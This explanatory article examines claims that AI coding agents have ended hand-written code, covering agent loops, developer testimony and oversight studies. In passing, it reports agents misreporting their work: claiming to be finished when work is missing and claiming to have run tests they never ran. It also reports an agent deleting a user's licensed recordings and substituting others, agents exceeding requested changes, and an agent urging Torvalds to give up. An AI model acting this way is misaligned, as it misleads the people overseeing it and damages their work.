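# Developers on Bluesky say AI has ended traditional coding: the claim and the evidence

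## What was reported, and how coding agents work

For most of the history of software, developers have done traditional coding, typing programs line by line in a programming language such as Python or Java. Since 2025, many have used coding agents to write code for them. A coding agent is a language model (an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) with tools that let it edit files, run commands and tests, and repeatedly correct its own work. In early 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica reported what developers on the social network Bluesky say about AI coding tools. Most said the tools work. One said he had built a feature in two weeks that would once have taken a year.

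These developers are Bluesky users, not the engineers who build it, and they are not a representative sample of the profession. People choose whether to post about a tool, and those who don't post because they have no strong opinion go uncounted. The posts can show that some working developers find the tools useful, but not how many do or how useful the tools are. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review that draws on 123 sources, treat practitioners' anecdotes as a hint about direction that needs checking against other evidence. They also found that self-reported productivity tends to differ from what independent researchers measure. The two-week claim needs such a check more than most because it depends on an estimate of how long finished work would have taken by another method.

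### Four things "coding" can mean

People disagree about whether coding is finished partly because they use the word "coding" to mean different things. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers split a bill between two cards. Someone has to decide that this is worth building and exactly what it should do. Someone has to design it, including where the program will store the two payments and what happens if the first card goes through and the second fails. Then someone types the code, and someone checks it by reading it, running tests and trying to buy something. A developer may use "coding" for any of these four tasks or for all of them together.

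Developers who say "traditional coding is over" usually mean that typing code by hand is over. People often hear a claim about all four activities, and so conclude that the occupation is over. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reported for Fortune that developers at leading technology companies had largely stopped writing code line by line. They still built software, but now spent their effort on a program's architecture and on directing the AI systems that typed the code.

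The line between typing code and the rest of software development is not fixed. In *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Bhati (2026) compared the traditional phases of a software project with the same phases when agents take part, and gave agents a role in every one. They draft the specification from a person's statement of intent, propose designs for a person to choose from, write code for a person to review, and generate the tests. Bhati described how projects could run this way but did not measure how many do. The companies that sell agents are aiming at it, though. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI wrote that software engineers "do far more than generate code" and offered its new model for the other work too, including debugging, user research and writing product requirements.

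The speedup on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If typing makes up a share *p* of the work, and an agent eliminates the typing but leaves the time for everything else unchanged, the speedup on the whole job is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 1.33 if typing is a quarter of the work, 2 if it is half, and 10 if it is nine tenths. So a very large speedup on a whole project implies either that typing was nearly all of the work or that the agent also shortened the deciding, designing and checking. Even a real speedup can overstate the value gain, which is the increase in the value of a worker's total output, because people also give agents small jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

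### How an agent repairs a failing test

A language model on its own can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, engineers put an ordinary program around it, called the harness, which carries out the actions requested in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction and background such as a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a request.

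Claude Code, the rival agent from the AI company Anthropic, works the same way. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of fixing the failing tests in a single file, `auth.ts`. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. The model first makes a tool call to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. In the next turn, the model calls tools to read the faulty file and the file that holds the tests. It then calls tools to edit the faulty file and run the tests again, and all three pass. The model's closing message reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop stops after four turns.

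That example is simple because the agent does not have to look for the right file and its first repair works. In other cases it has to search the project for the relevant code, as it does in the version of this example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The first repair may also fail. Suppose two of the three tests pass but the third still fails because the program accepts a login that should have expired. The harness appends the error message to the prompt like any other result, so nobody has to copy and paste it. The model then proposes another edit, and the tests run again. A larger job, such as reorganising the login system and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls.

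Once the tests pass, the agent can submit its work as a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. In code review, a person or an automated reviewer checks the pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code.

The loop stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is right. Passing tests are better evidence, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and in many projects the agent writes some of the tests itself. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* has the user check the result by hand before writing the next instruction, and recommends giving the agent checks with measurable outcomes so that it can do more of the verifying itself. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whose view Nolan reported, argued that automated testing makes coding easier to automate than other office work may be.

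Long sessions cause a different problem. Every result is added to the prompt, and a model can handle only so much text at once, a limit that engineers call the context window. As the text nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may then get lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which it says the harness includes in every request. This doesn't matter for a three-test repair, but it matters a good deal for a job that runs all day, where a rule given at nine in the morning, such as never touching the payments table, must still hold at five.

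How closely a person watches the loop depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each command. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes a plan without changing the source files. In automatic mode, a second AI component reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, describes a tool that needs explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands. That description no longer fits the default very well, because Anthropic says recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in automatic mode. The user can still interrupt at any time and decide what code ships, but may see far fewer of the steps in between.

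### Autocomplete and vibe coding

Autocomplete suggests the rest of a line or function, which the developer accepts or rejects before continuing to type. It doesn't run tests or check whether the suggestion worked. A chatbot can write longer pieces of code, but the user must copy them into the project by hand. Teaching material from the University of Virginia distinguishes chatbots, which users paste code into, from agents, which work directly in the developer's files.

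Vibe coding means building software by instructing an AI, whatever the tool, without reading or understanding the resulting code. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, coined the term on 2 February 2025 in a post about giving in to the vibes and forgetting "that the code even exists". The following month, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison argued that a developer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line a model wrote is not vibe coding but using the model "as a typing assistant". Michels and colleagues adopt this distinction.

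One developer may read each of an agent's changes before merging it, while another using the same agent checks only whether the program runs. The most extreme account that Michels and colleagues collected comes from the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single project without stopping to read the code. (Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and the review advises reading his later material with that in mind.) Developers who work in either way can say that AI wrote all of their code, since they typed none of it, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone understands the program.

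### From autocomplete to the models of late 2026

Autocomplete is older than language models. Michels and colleagues trace it to IntelliSense, a 1996 Microsoft feature that looked up names a programmer might want next but could not write anything new. That changed in 2021, when OpenAI published a model, also named Codex, that solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. GitHub Copilot, which used that model to suggest code inside the editor, appeared as a preview in June 2021 and opened to everyone a year later. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Developers could now describe a problem in ordinary language, paste the answer into their project, run it, and paste the error back into the chat, doing by hand what a harness does in a coding agent. From 2023 the editor Cursor put the chat next to the code, which removed most of the pasting, though developers still reviewed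 and tested each change.

Agents reached ordinary developers in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview early in the year, as Bhati recounts, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of its Codex agent in April. The models they used then improved quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison (2025) noted that day, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, that OpenAI and Google had also released new models within the past week. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had on the two-hour test the company gives applicants for performance engineering jobs, using a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. The company added that the test does not measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop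 over years.

GPT‑5.3‑Codex followed on 5 February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week. OpenAI reported that its new model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, up from its predecessor's 64.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering problems in four programming languages, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. The model improved more at operating a computer than at solving the harder coding problems. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* emphasized longer tasks, larger codebases, and teams of agents that work in parallel. Developers told Nolan that the shift had been under way for about a year, and some argued that the February releases mainly made people outside the field notice it.

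Those models are now several generations old. The strongest on general release are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and Willison (2026) covered OpenAI's release eight days later in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work on loosely specified engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are helper agents that it assigns parts of a job. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test for coding agents, against 32.4% for the previous version, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra) and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

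Developers who posted on Bluesky in early 2026 were describing weaker tools than today's, and a trial from early 2025 tested even weaker ones. Agents' failure at a task in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that they fail at it now. Findings about people, such as how carefully they review code or how they learn a skill, probably stay accurate for longer.

Developers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some say that writing code by hand is finished, and that professionals who still do it are sentimental or slow. Others agree that agents can write the code, but say the results are good only if a skilled person directs the work closely and reads the output. A third group thinks the change is harmful. They expect more code than anyone can review, and with it technical debt, the extra work created later by design shortcuts. They also worry about legacy code, old programs still in use whose developers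 have often left without documenting them, and about beginners who may never learn to understand such programs.

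## The case that writing code by hand is finished

Ryan Dahl created Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. On 19 January 2026 he posted that "the era of humans writing code is over". In the full post, which Van Zonneveld (2026) reproduced in *Stages of grief in AI development*, Dahl made the narrower claim that software engineers still have work to do, but that it no longer includes writing syntax directly.

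### Who says they have stopped

In February 2026 Gustav Söderström, co-CEO of Spotify, told investors that the company's best developers "have not written a single line of code since December". According to Nolan, an engineer commuting to work can ask Claude Code from a phone for a bug fix or a new feature, then merge the result before arriving. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the same month that he had written no code for over two months. His team had built Claude Cowork, a file-management tool for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

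Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made the boldest claim, in an essay viewed more than 50 million times on X. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) says he tells an agent what an app should do and roughly how it should look, then leaves for four hours. He says the agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and revises whatever falls short. When he tests the result, he says, "it's usually perfect".

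All three have a stake in the claim. Söderström was speaking to investors, Cherny runs the product, and Shumer leads one AI company and invests in others. Söderström's numbers are also weak evidence. He did not say how many developers he counts among the best, and the roughly 50 features he credited to this way of working shipped in 2025, mostly before those developers stopped writing code themselves.

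Programmers who don't sell coding tools are better witnesses. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, advised against coding agents in July 2025. He wrote that language models produced fragile and bloated code when left alone with anything difficult, so he copied code to and from a chat window by hand to follow every step. He added that once agents did superb work, "I'll be the first to switch". He had switched by January 2026, when he wrote in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* that for most projects "writing the code yourself is no longer sensible", except for fun. He also wrote that he did not want AI to succeed economically. He isn't neutral, since he had been predicting something like this since before ChatGPT, but he had thought it was years away.

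Chris Wellons left his employer of nearly two decades in February 2026 for one that encourages AI use. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career*, Wellons (2026) reported that by March he no longer wrote any code at work. By his second week he had made substantial changes across a large, unfamiliar C++ program, which he said would have been impossible without AI, though he declined to put a number on the speedup. He pays for Anthropic's agent at home, but he called the company's software buggier than the industry average and complained that it ignores bug reports. Ben Werdmuller, a self-described AI sceptic, wrote of the tools in *Good vibes, bad vendors* (2026) that "It works", though he is harsher than Wellons about the vendors and says they trained their models on stolen work.

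Like the Bluesky posts, these accounts can't show how common the experience is. Some developers have also gone back to coding by hand. Paul Dix, co-founder of the database company InfluxDB, did so for a while after trying agents on several real projects. According to the notes for *Building the machine that builds the machine*, a Changelog podcast interview with him, by then he was letting AI write the code again, "but with a lot more oversight".

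### The argument in premises

Few of these writers set out their reasoning step by step. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Agents now produce acceptable code for most programming tasks from a description in plain language.
2. Directing an agent takes a person less effort than typing the code.
3. Agents can run tests, so they find and repair many of their own mistakes.
4. The models keep improving, so the tasks they fail at become fewer.

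If all this is true, a developer who types code is choosing the slower method, and typing it will be the exception. Wellons expects to still write code by hand occasionally, the way he plays shogi (Japanese chess) at weekends.

### Is the code acceptable?

Sanfilippo gave examples that other programmers could judge. In one week, by prompting and occasionally inspecting the code, he extended a library that handles typed input and built a testing tool for it. In the Redis tests, Claude Code tracked down intermittent failures that depended on timing and were tedious to reproduce. In five minutes, it also wrote a 700-line library in C for running a small language model. The library gave the same output as PyTorch, the standard software, but ran about 15% slower.

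Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he objected that Shumer gave no data to show that agents can write whole complex apps without errors. Shumer had also cited a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, without saying that the AI only has to succeed half the time. To counter Shumer's phrase "usually perfect", Marcus cited the experience of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was building an app with recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use. Claude Code deleted the recordings and replaced them with AI-generated sounds that were all subtly wrong.

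Marcus is right that the essay contains no data, and one person's good Monday is weak evidence about most tasks. But an agent can save time even if it often fails. Suppose a job takes five hours by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, the developer needs two attempts on average, or one hour of work. In general, the agent saves time on average if (*d* + *v*)/*p* is less than the time by hand, where *d* is the time to describe the job, *v* the time to check the result and *p* the chance of success.

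That calculation assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the developer notices every failure. But an agent that misunderstood a job once may well misunderstand it again, and subtly wrong sounds are easy to miss. A friend of Marcus's, a skilled programmer, said Shumer's account matched his own experience "sometimes", and that this made the tools more dangerous, because people relax as the output looks closer to right.

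The two sides are closer than the insults suggest. Marcus conceded that something had changed and that the newest systems could run with less supervision. Chilson and Frazier (2026), who borrowed Shumer's title for their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, called his essay irresponsible but agreed that AI can complete complex, time-intensive tasks at record speed. The two sides still disagree about how often the results are wrong without anyone noticing.

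### Is directing an agent less work?

Sanfilippo's fourth example bears on this most directly. He had recently changed the internals of Redis Streams, the part of the database that stores sequences of events. He then gave Claude Code his design document, and it reproduced the changes in 20 minutes or less, much of which passed because he was slow to approve commands. Few comparisons come this close to having a person and an AI do the same job, but the 20 minutes don't include the design work, which Sanfilippo had already done and written down.

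Wellons spent most of his largest personal project testing code that AI agents had written. He wanted a version of Quilt, an old program for managing sets of changes to source code, that would run easily on Windows. He had one agent write tests based on the original program and its documentation, then ran them against the original to check that the tests were right. Another agent wrote the new program to pass those tests, with Wellons guiding its architecture. That took a day. He spent the next three days trying out builds, noting bugs and finding gaps in the tests. The result had about 9,000 lines of program code and about as many lines of tests, and he had not read most of it.

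Four days is a short time for a program he had long wanted but never found the energy to write, but he still spent three of them on work that agents had not eliminated. A developer can truthfully say "I wrote no code" after a week of hard work, so Cherny's and Söderström's statements don't show how much work was involved or whether AI made it quicker. Marcus pointed to another METR study, in which some programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

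Typing has an advantage in this comparison because programmers often think while they type. A programmer who already knows the exact two-line change may finish it before an agent has read the file. The claim that typing is finished can still hold as long as such cases stay rare.

### Why programming suits automation

The argument is stronger for code than for legal advice or marketing because machines can check code, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. Very bad code won't compile, meaning the computer can't translate it into a form it can run, and code that does compile may fail its tests. There is no compiler for legal work, and a machine can't test a medical treatment plan in a second. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each other about the quality of AI output only about 71%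 of the time.

Such checks tell a working agent what to repair, and they also help developers train the model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that passed. Willison's *2025*, a review of that year in language models, dates the wide use of this method to OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. Because code runs in virtual environments, a company can repeat this process at enormous scale without paying an expert to grade each answer.

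Programmers have also published vast amounts of working code for models to learn from. Sanfilippo says he is glad that they learned from his. The supply is uneven, though. Willison described a recurring worry that models will steer developers towards the tools best represented in their training data. Wellons ran into a similar limit with C, the language he normally uses. He found that agents understood his safer, less conventional way of writing it but could not work effectively in it, so he had Quilt rewritten in C++.

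In the best demonstrations of self-correction, a working program already existed. Wellons said he could not have made his version of Quilt without the original to test against. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and created Bun, a rival to Node.js, also had a working program to test against. Willison recounts that Sumner used agents to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. The pull request added over a million lines. Bun's tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and they made about a million separate checks. Sumner spent most of those days reading the agents' output for problems and changing their instructions when he found any. At list prices the job would have cost around $165,000. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed.

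Dix thinks that saying the old program made the work easy understates the achievement. By August 2026 he was arguing, in an essay titled *The end of programming*, that AI can produce highly complex software if a person can build a verification system and give proper direction. That condition is hard to meet for a new product, because no older program defines the right answer and somebody has to decide what the tests should check. Kahn adds that much AI-written code passes its basic tests but is inefficient or insecure, and that agents sometimes report running tests that they never ran. Cherny himself said in September 2026 that Claude's code should meet a higher standard than code written by people. Without the many automated tests and reviews that Anthropic uses, he said, a team can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain".

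Agents also sometimes give up. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, described a gruelling search for a fault in a graphics driver. The AI did much of the grunt work and wrote the final description of the fix, but it told him several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report. Torvalds kept pushing, and they found the fault.

### Will the exceptions shrink?

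Sanfilippo changed his mind in six months, and Wellons calls everything he wrote about AI in late 2024 obsolete. Many developers date the change to November 2025. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the models released around then were only incrementally better, but that they crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became solvable. That would explain why so many programmers reported that they had stopped writing code by hand within the same few months.

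Shumer extrapolated further, writing in February 2026 that if AI "even kind of works" at something today, it would almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. Torvalds's driver fault came almost exactly six months later, and he did not describe the help he got as near perfect. Scores on coding tests have still risen quickly, and those on FrontierCode 2.0 have plenty of room to rise further.

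Price has become a constraint as well. Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted in August 2026, wrote that each new model used to cost the same as the last or less, but Claude Fable cost so much more that teams began to choose which work to give it. He found the cheaper models good enough for most code, so developers still don't need to go back to typing it. The case also doesn't depend on further progress, which matters only for the jobs that agents can't yet do. If the models never improved again, Sanfilippo would still have little reason to type out another 700-line library.

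Kahn suspected that the exceptions were larger than the enthusiasts realised. He noted that the loudest enthusiasts work alone or at young AI companies, without old systems or compliance rules to slow them down. That describes Shumer well, but not Wellons, who was changing a large existing program for an employer, or Sanfilippo, who was working on a database that thousands of other programs depend on. Banks and hospitals with decades of undocumented code are a harder case, and none of these witnesses works in one.

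### What is left for people

André Medeiros, a web and mobile developer known for his open-source libraries, expects 2026 to be the last year in which he writes code by hand. In *Farewell, programming* (2026), he says he now reviews pull requests, designs products, plans, talks to customers and builds teams, and he refuses to call this programming. He expects people to remember software engineering as a short-lived occupation, like that of the people called "computers" who once did calculations for a living. D. Richard Hipp, who created the database SQLite, sees more continuity. In remarks that Willison quoted in July 2026, Hipp recalled that companies once paid COBOL programmers to write every search of a large data set. When the query language SQL let people specify what they wanted, he said, the programmers' job "just changed a little bit".

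Many in this camp say they build more than before. Wellons has made changes to his own tools that he had wanted for years but that would have taken hours of tedious work. Sanfilippo built a testing tool that he could never have justified for a side project. These gains are real, but they come from work that had been too low a priority to do, so the gain in value may be much smaller than the speedup.

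Whether people enjoy the change depends on what they liked about programming. Medeiros wanted to make software and won't miss the typing that strained his wrists. Sanfilippo says the fun was always in building and is "still there, untouched". Jeremy Scheff, in *My obituary for programming*, mourns a job that paid people to solve tricky logic puzzles. Agents now solve those puzzles, and finishing a program sooner is little comfort to programmers who enjoyed solving them.

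Developers who have stopped writing code by hand disagree about whether they still need to read it. Wellons still spends much of his working time reading and understanding code, though he didn't read most of the code in his version of Quilt. Medeiros thinks 2026 may be one of the last years in which he reads any. By July 2026, Sanfilippo thought reading code line by line was mostly pointless. He argued that nobody can properly review 5,000 lines a day, and that the time is better spent on testing and on questioning the agent about its design. He distinguished this from vibe coding. Agents wrote all the code in his software for running language models, but he says nobody could get it to work just by asking for it, without understanding the design. He still checks all the AI-written code that goes into Redis, out of respect for the programmers who will edit those files by hand.

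## The case for agents under close human direction

Other developers also have agents write their code but expect to keep reading it. They hold that agents work well when someone who understands the code sets the task and checks the result, and badly otherwise. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) half-jokingly proposed the title as a name for this way of working, in which experienced professionals use agents but stay accountable for the software. By February 2026 he thought "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred name.

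In August 2026, Graham Dumpleton, known for the Python library wrapt, described building wrapture, a new tool for testing and tracing Python programs. An AI wrote every line of its code and documentation. In remarks that Willison quoted, Dumpleton refused to call this vibe coding because the design came from someone who had spent years on this kind of software and knew exactly what the result needed to be.

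### How experienced developers direct agents

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing, and surveyed 99 more (*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, 2025). Nine of the 13 carefully read every change, and all nine were working in a field they knew. Three others, working outside their expertise, did not necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and tried out the program. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the architecture. The survey drew on people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, so it probably over-represents enthusiasts. Respondents enjoyed working with agents, but none thought agents suitable for working completely alone.

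Supervision was still common a year later. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Forty-one percent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call directing, evaluating and correcting AI output "supervisory engineering work".

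These studies describe what developers do, but don't measure whether it helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to have got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

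Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and users who ask for more checks leave more evidence of success. The result also supports only part of the case for close direction, because the expertise linked to success was knowledge of the task rather than of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

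### The method, step by step

One developer whom Huang and colleagues watched wanted users of a text annotation program to be able to score each annotation from 1 to 4. The developer began by specifying that a user would hover over an annotation and press a number key, a small bubble would show the score, and saving would store it. In the same specification, the developer told the agent to ignore, for now, a side panel that listed the annotations.

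Writing the task down precisely enough catches misunderstandings about the goal. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. One gave the example of asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may simply add T as another stop, even though the program needs a new setting for the length of the break.

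The developer then writes a plan or asks the agent to draft one. Reading the plan lets the developer catch a wrong approach while one sentence is still enough to correct it. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans helped but poor ones led to worse results than having no plan. Agents also often departed from the plan, so the code still needs checking after the plan is approved. Yet several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

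The developer then splits the work and requests one small change. The plan for the annotation scores had three parts: extend the data format, listen for the number keys and draw the bubbles. The developer ended the prompt by asking for only the first. Two of the other developers had plans of 70 or more steps but never ran more than six at once. Splitting the work prevents a problem that one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described, in which an agent makes an important technical decision, forgets it hours later and makes a different one elsewhere. It also makes unrequested edits easier to spot, because a developer who asked for a new data field knows roughly which files should change.

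Running the tests catches only the crashes and broken behaviour that they cover. Tests the agent wrote are weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

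*SWE Atlas* (2026) shows how this can happen. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming email. The researchers replaced the whole function with an instruction to return zero, and the test still passed, because the model had chosen messages the program had already seen, which the function is supposed to ignore. Willison and his collaborator Alex Garcia guard against this by dividing the work. For most of the security flaws they fixed in the database tool Datasette in September 2026, one produced a test that exposed the flaw and the other produced the fix.

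After the tests, the developer reads the diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes. This can catch faults that no test covers, damage to other parts of the program, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, which close direction would have given them.

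Finally, the developer merges or rejects the change. Rejecting a small change wastes little work, but a developer who asks for a repair has to read the diff again, because the agent may have altered something else.

### When delegation is safe

Huang and colleagues counted how many survey responses described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
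|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

These are opinions about the models of 2025, and some of the counts are tiny. The pattern still makes sense if the main danger is an error that nobody notices. The earlier formula for the average time spent describing and checking a job, (*d* + *v*)/*p*, holds only if developers notice every failure. If the accepted code is more likely than handwritten code to contain a hidden error, by a probability *q*, and such an error takes *c* hours to fix, the average time becomes (*d* + *v*)/*p* + *qc*. When *q* is 5%, an error that takes two hours to fix adds six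 minutes to the job on average. One that takes 200 hours adds ten hours, which can easily exceed the time saved.

Clear specifications and good tests lower *q*. Familiar technology does too, because the reviewer can recognise a mistake. Reading code is a much weaker check when the reviewer doesn't know the language well. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed someone who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and who said of the lines they reviewed that "they looked legit".

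*c* is lower when a mistake is easy to reverse. A developer can fix a badly placed button in a minute, but undoing a faulty code change doesn't restore the customer records it has already overwritten. If the corruption caused no error message, nobody may know which records to restore.

Security boundaries are hard to get right because attackers look for cases that no test covers. Reviewing the diff also misses some risks, since an agent can read a file of passwords while it works and leave no trace in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully read nearly all of an agent's code still frequently let at least one kind of action through without a close look.

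### A billing rule that nobody wrote down

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, tested an agent on software that has run shopping malls for over two decades and contains many undocumented rules. Claude Code translated 12 features into a modern language without human feedback. The researchers checked whether the new versions kept the old business rules and stored the same data. Equivalence averaged 92% for simple features but 47% for the two most complex. They did not test a closely directed agent, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors a reviewer would have prevented.

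In a made-up example involving a similar system, the mall's owner now wants every shop to pay at least €20 a month for water. The agent finds the line that multiplies consumption by price and adds another that raises any smaller amount to €20. Further down, the old program skips every invoice for zero. Nobody recorded why, but this is how the mall has avoided billing empty units for 20 years. After the agent's change, those units would be billed €20 a month.

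| Unit | Water used | Old invoice | New invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 12 m³ | €48 | €48 |
| Kiosk | 3 m³ | €12 | €20 |
| Empty unit | 0 m³ | none | €20 |

The charge for the empty unit is no longer zero, so the program invoices the former tenant. *AgentModernize* (2026) calls such a requirement an implicit rule, meaning one that nobody stated but that a reader can infer from patterns in the code, such as default values.

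Every existing test passes because the tests cover only units with tenants. The agent adds a test for the kiosk, which also passes. It may also add a test that zero consumption costs €20, which would record the mistake as correct behaviour. The specification and the plan both require every shop to pay at least €20, and the diff adds one sensible line.

A reviewer who knows the business remembers that some units are always empty and asks how the program avoids billing them, while one who knows the code remembers that zero has a special meaning further down. Either can then run the old and new versions on last month's readings and compare the invoices. Only shops that used some water but owed less than €20 should see a difference, so an invoice for a unit that had none before is a warning. The reviewer should also ask the owner whether a tenant who has closed for renovation must pay the minimum,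 because the answer isn't in the code.

A current model might spot the skipped invoices unprompted, and would very probably find them if someone asked what else depends on a charge of zero, but the hard part is knowing to ask. In one case in *PRAXIS* (2026), an agent was unaware of an undocumented agreement between two components, and nothing in the code indicated that anything was missing. The agent confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that agents may also recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover.

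### Is close direction a habit from weaker models?

Critics of close direction can point out that much of the evidence for it comes from 2025, and that Huang and colleagues themselves expected better tools to reduce the need for line-by-line review. Review also slows the work, since an agent may finish a change in five minutes and then wait an hour for its reviewer. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

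Even Willison, who named the disciplined approach, has relaxed it. In May, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production software. He compared this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. In August, he wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. He argued that what matters is being able to instruct an agent confidently and then verify the result confidently, by whatever means.

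Willison also raised the best objection to his own argument. He wrote that Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. Each time code he hasn't read turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. His example of work that needs no review was routine code that runs a database query and returns the result. Success at that is little evidence that an agent will handle an old billing rule correctly.

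An agent's track record also leaves out the errors that nobody found. If the invoices for empty units go to addresses where nobody opens them, the developer will count the change as a success for months. The agent is unlikely to notice the error itself. In *FeatureArc*, agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

Developers can direct an agent closely without supervising it constantly. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. A developer can accept an agent's prototype without reading the code and still review a change to the billing code line by line.

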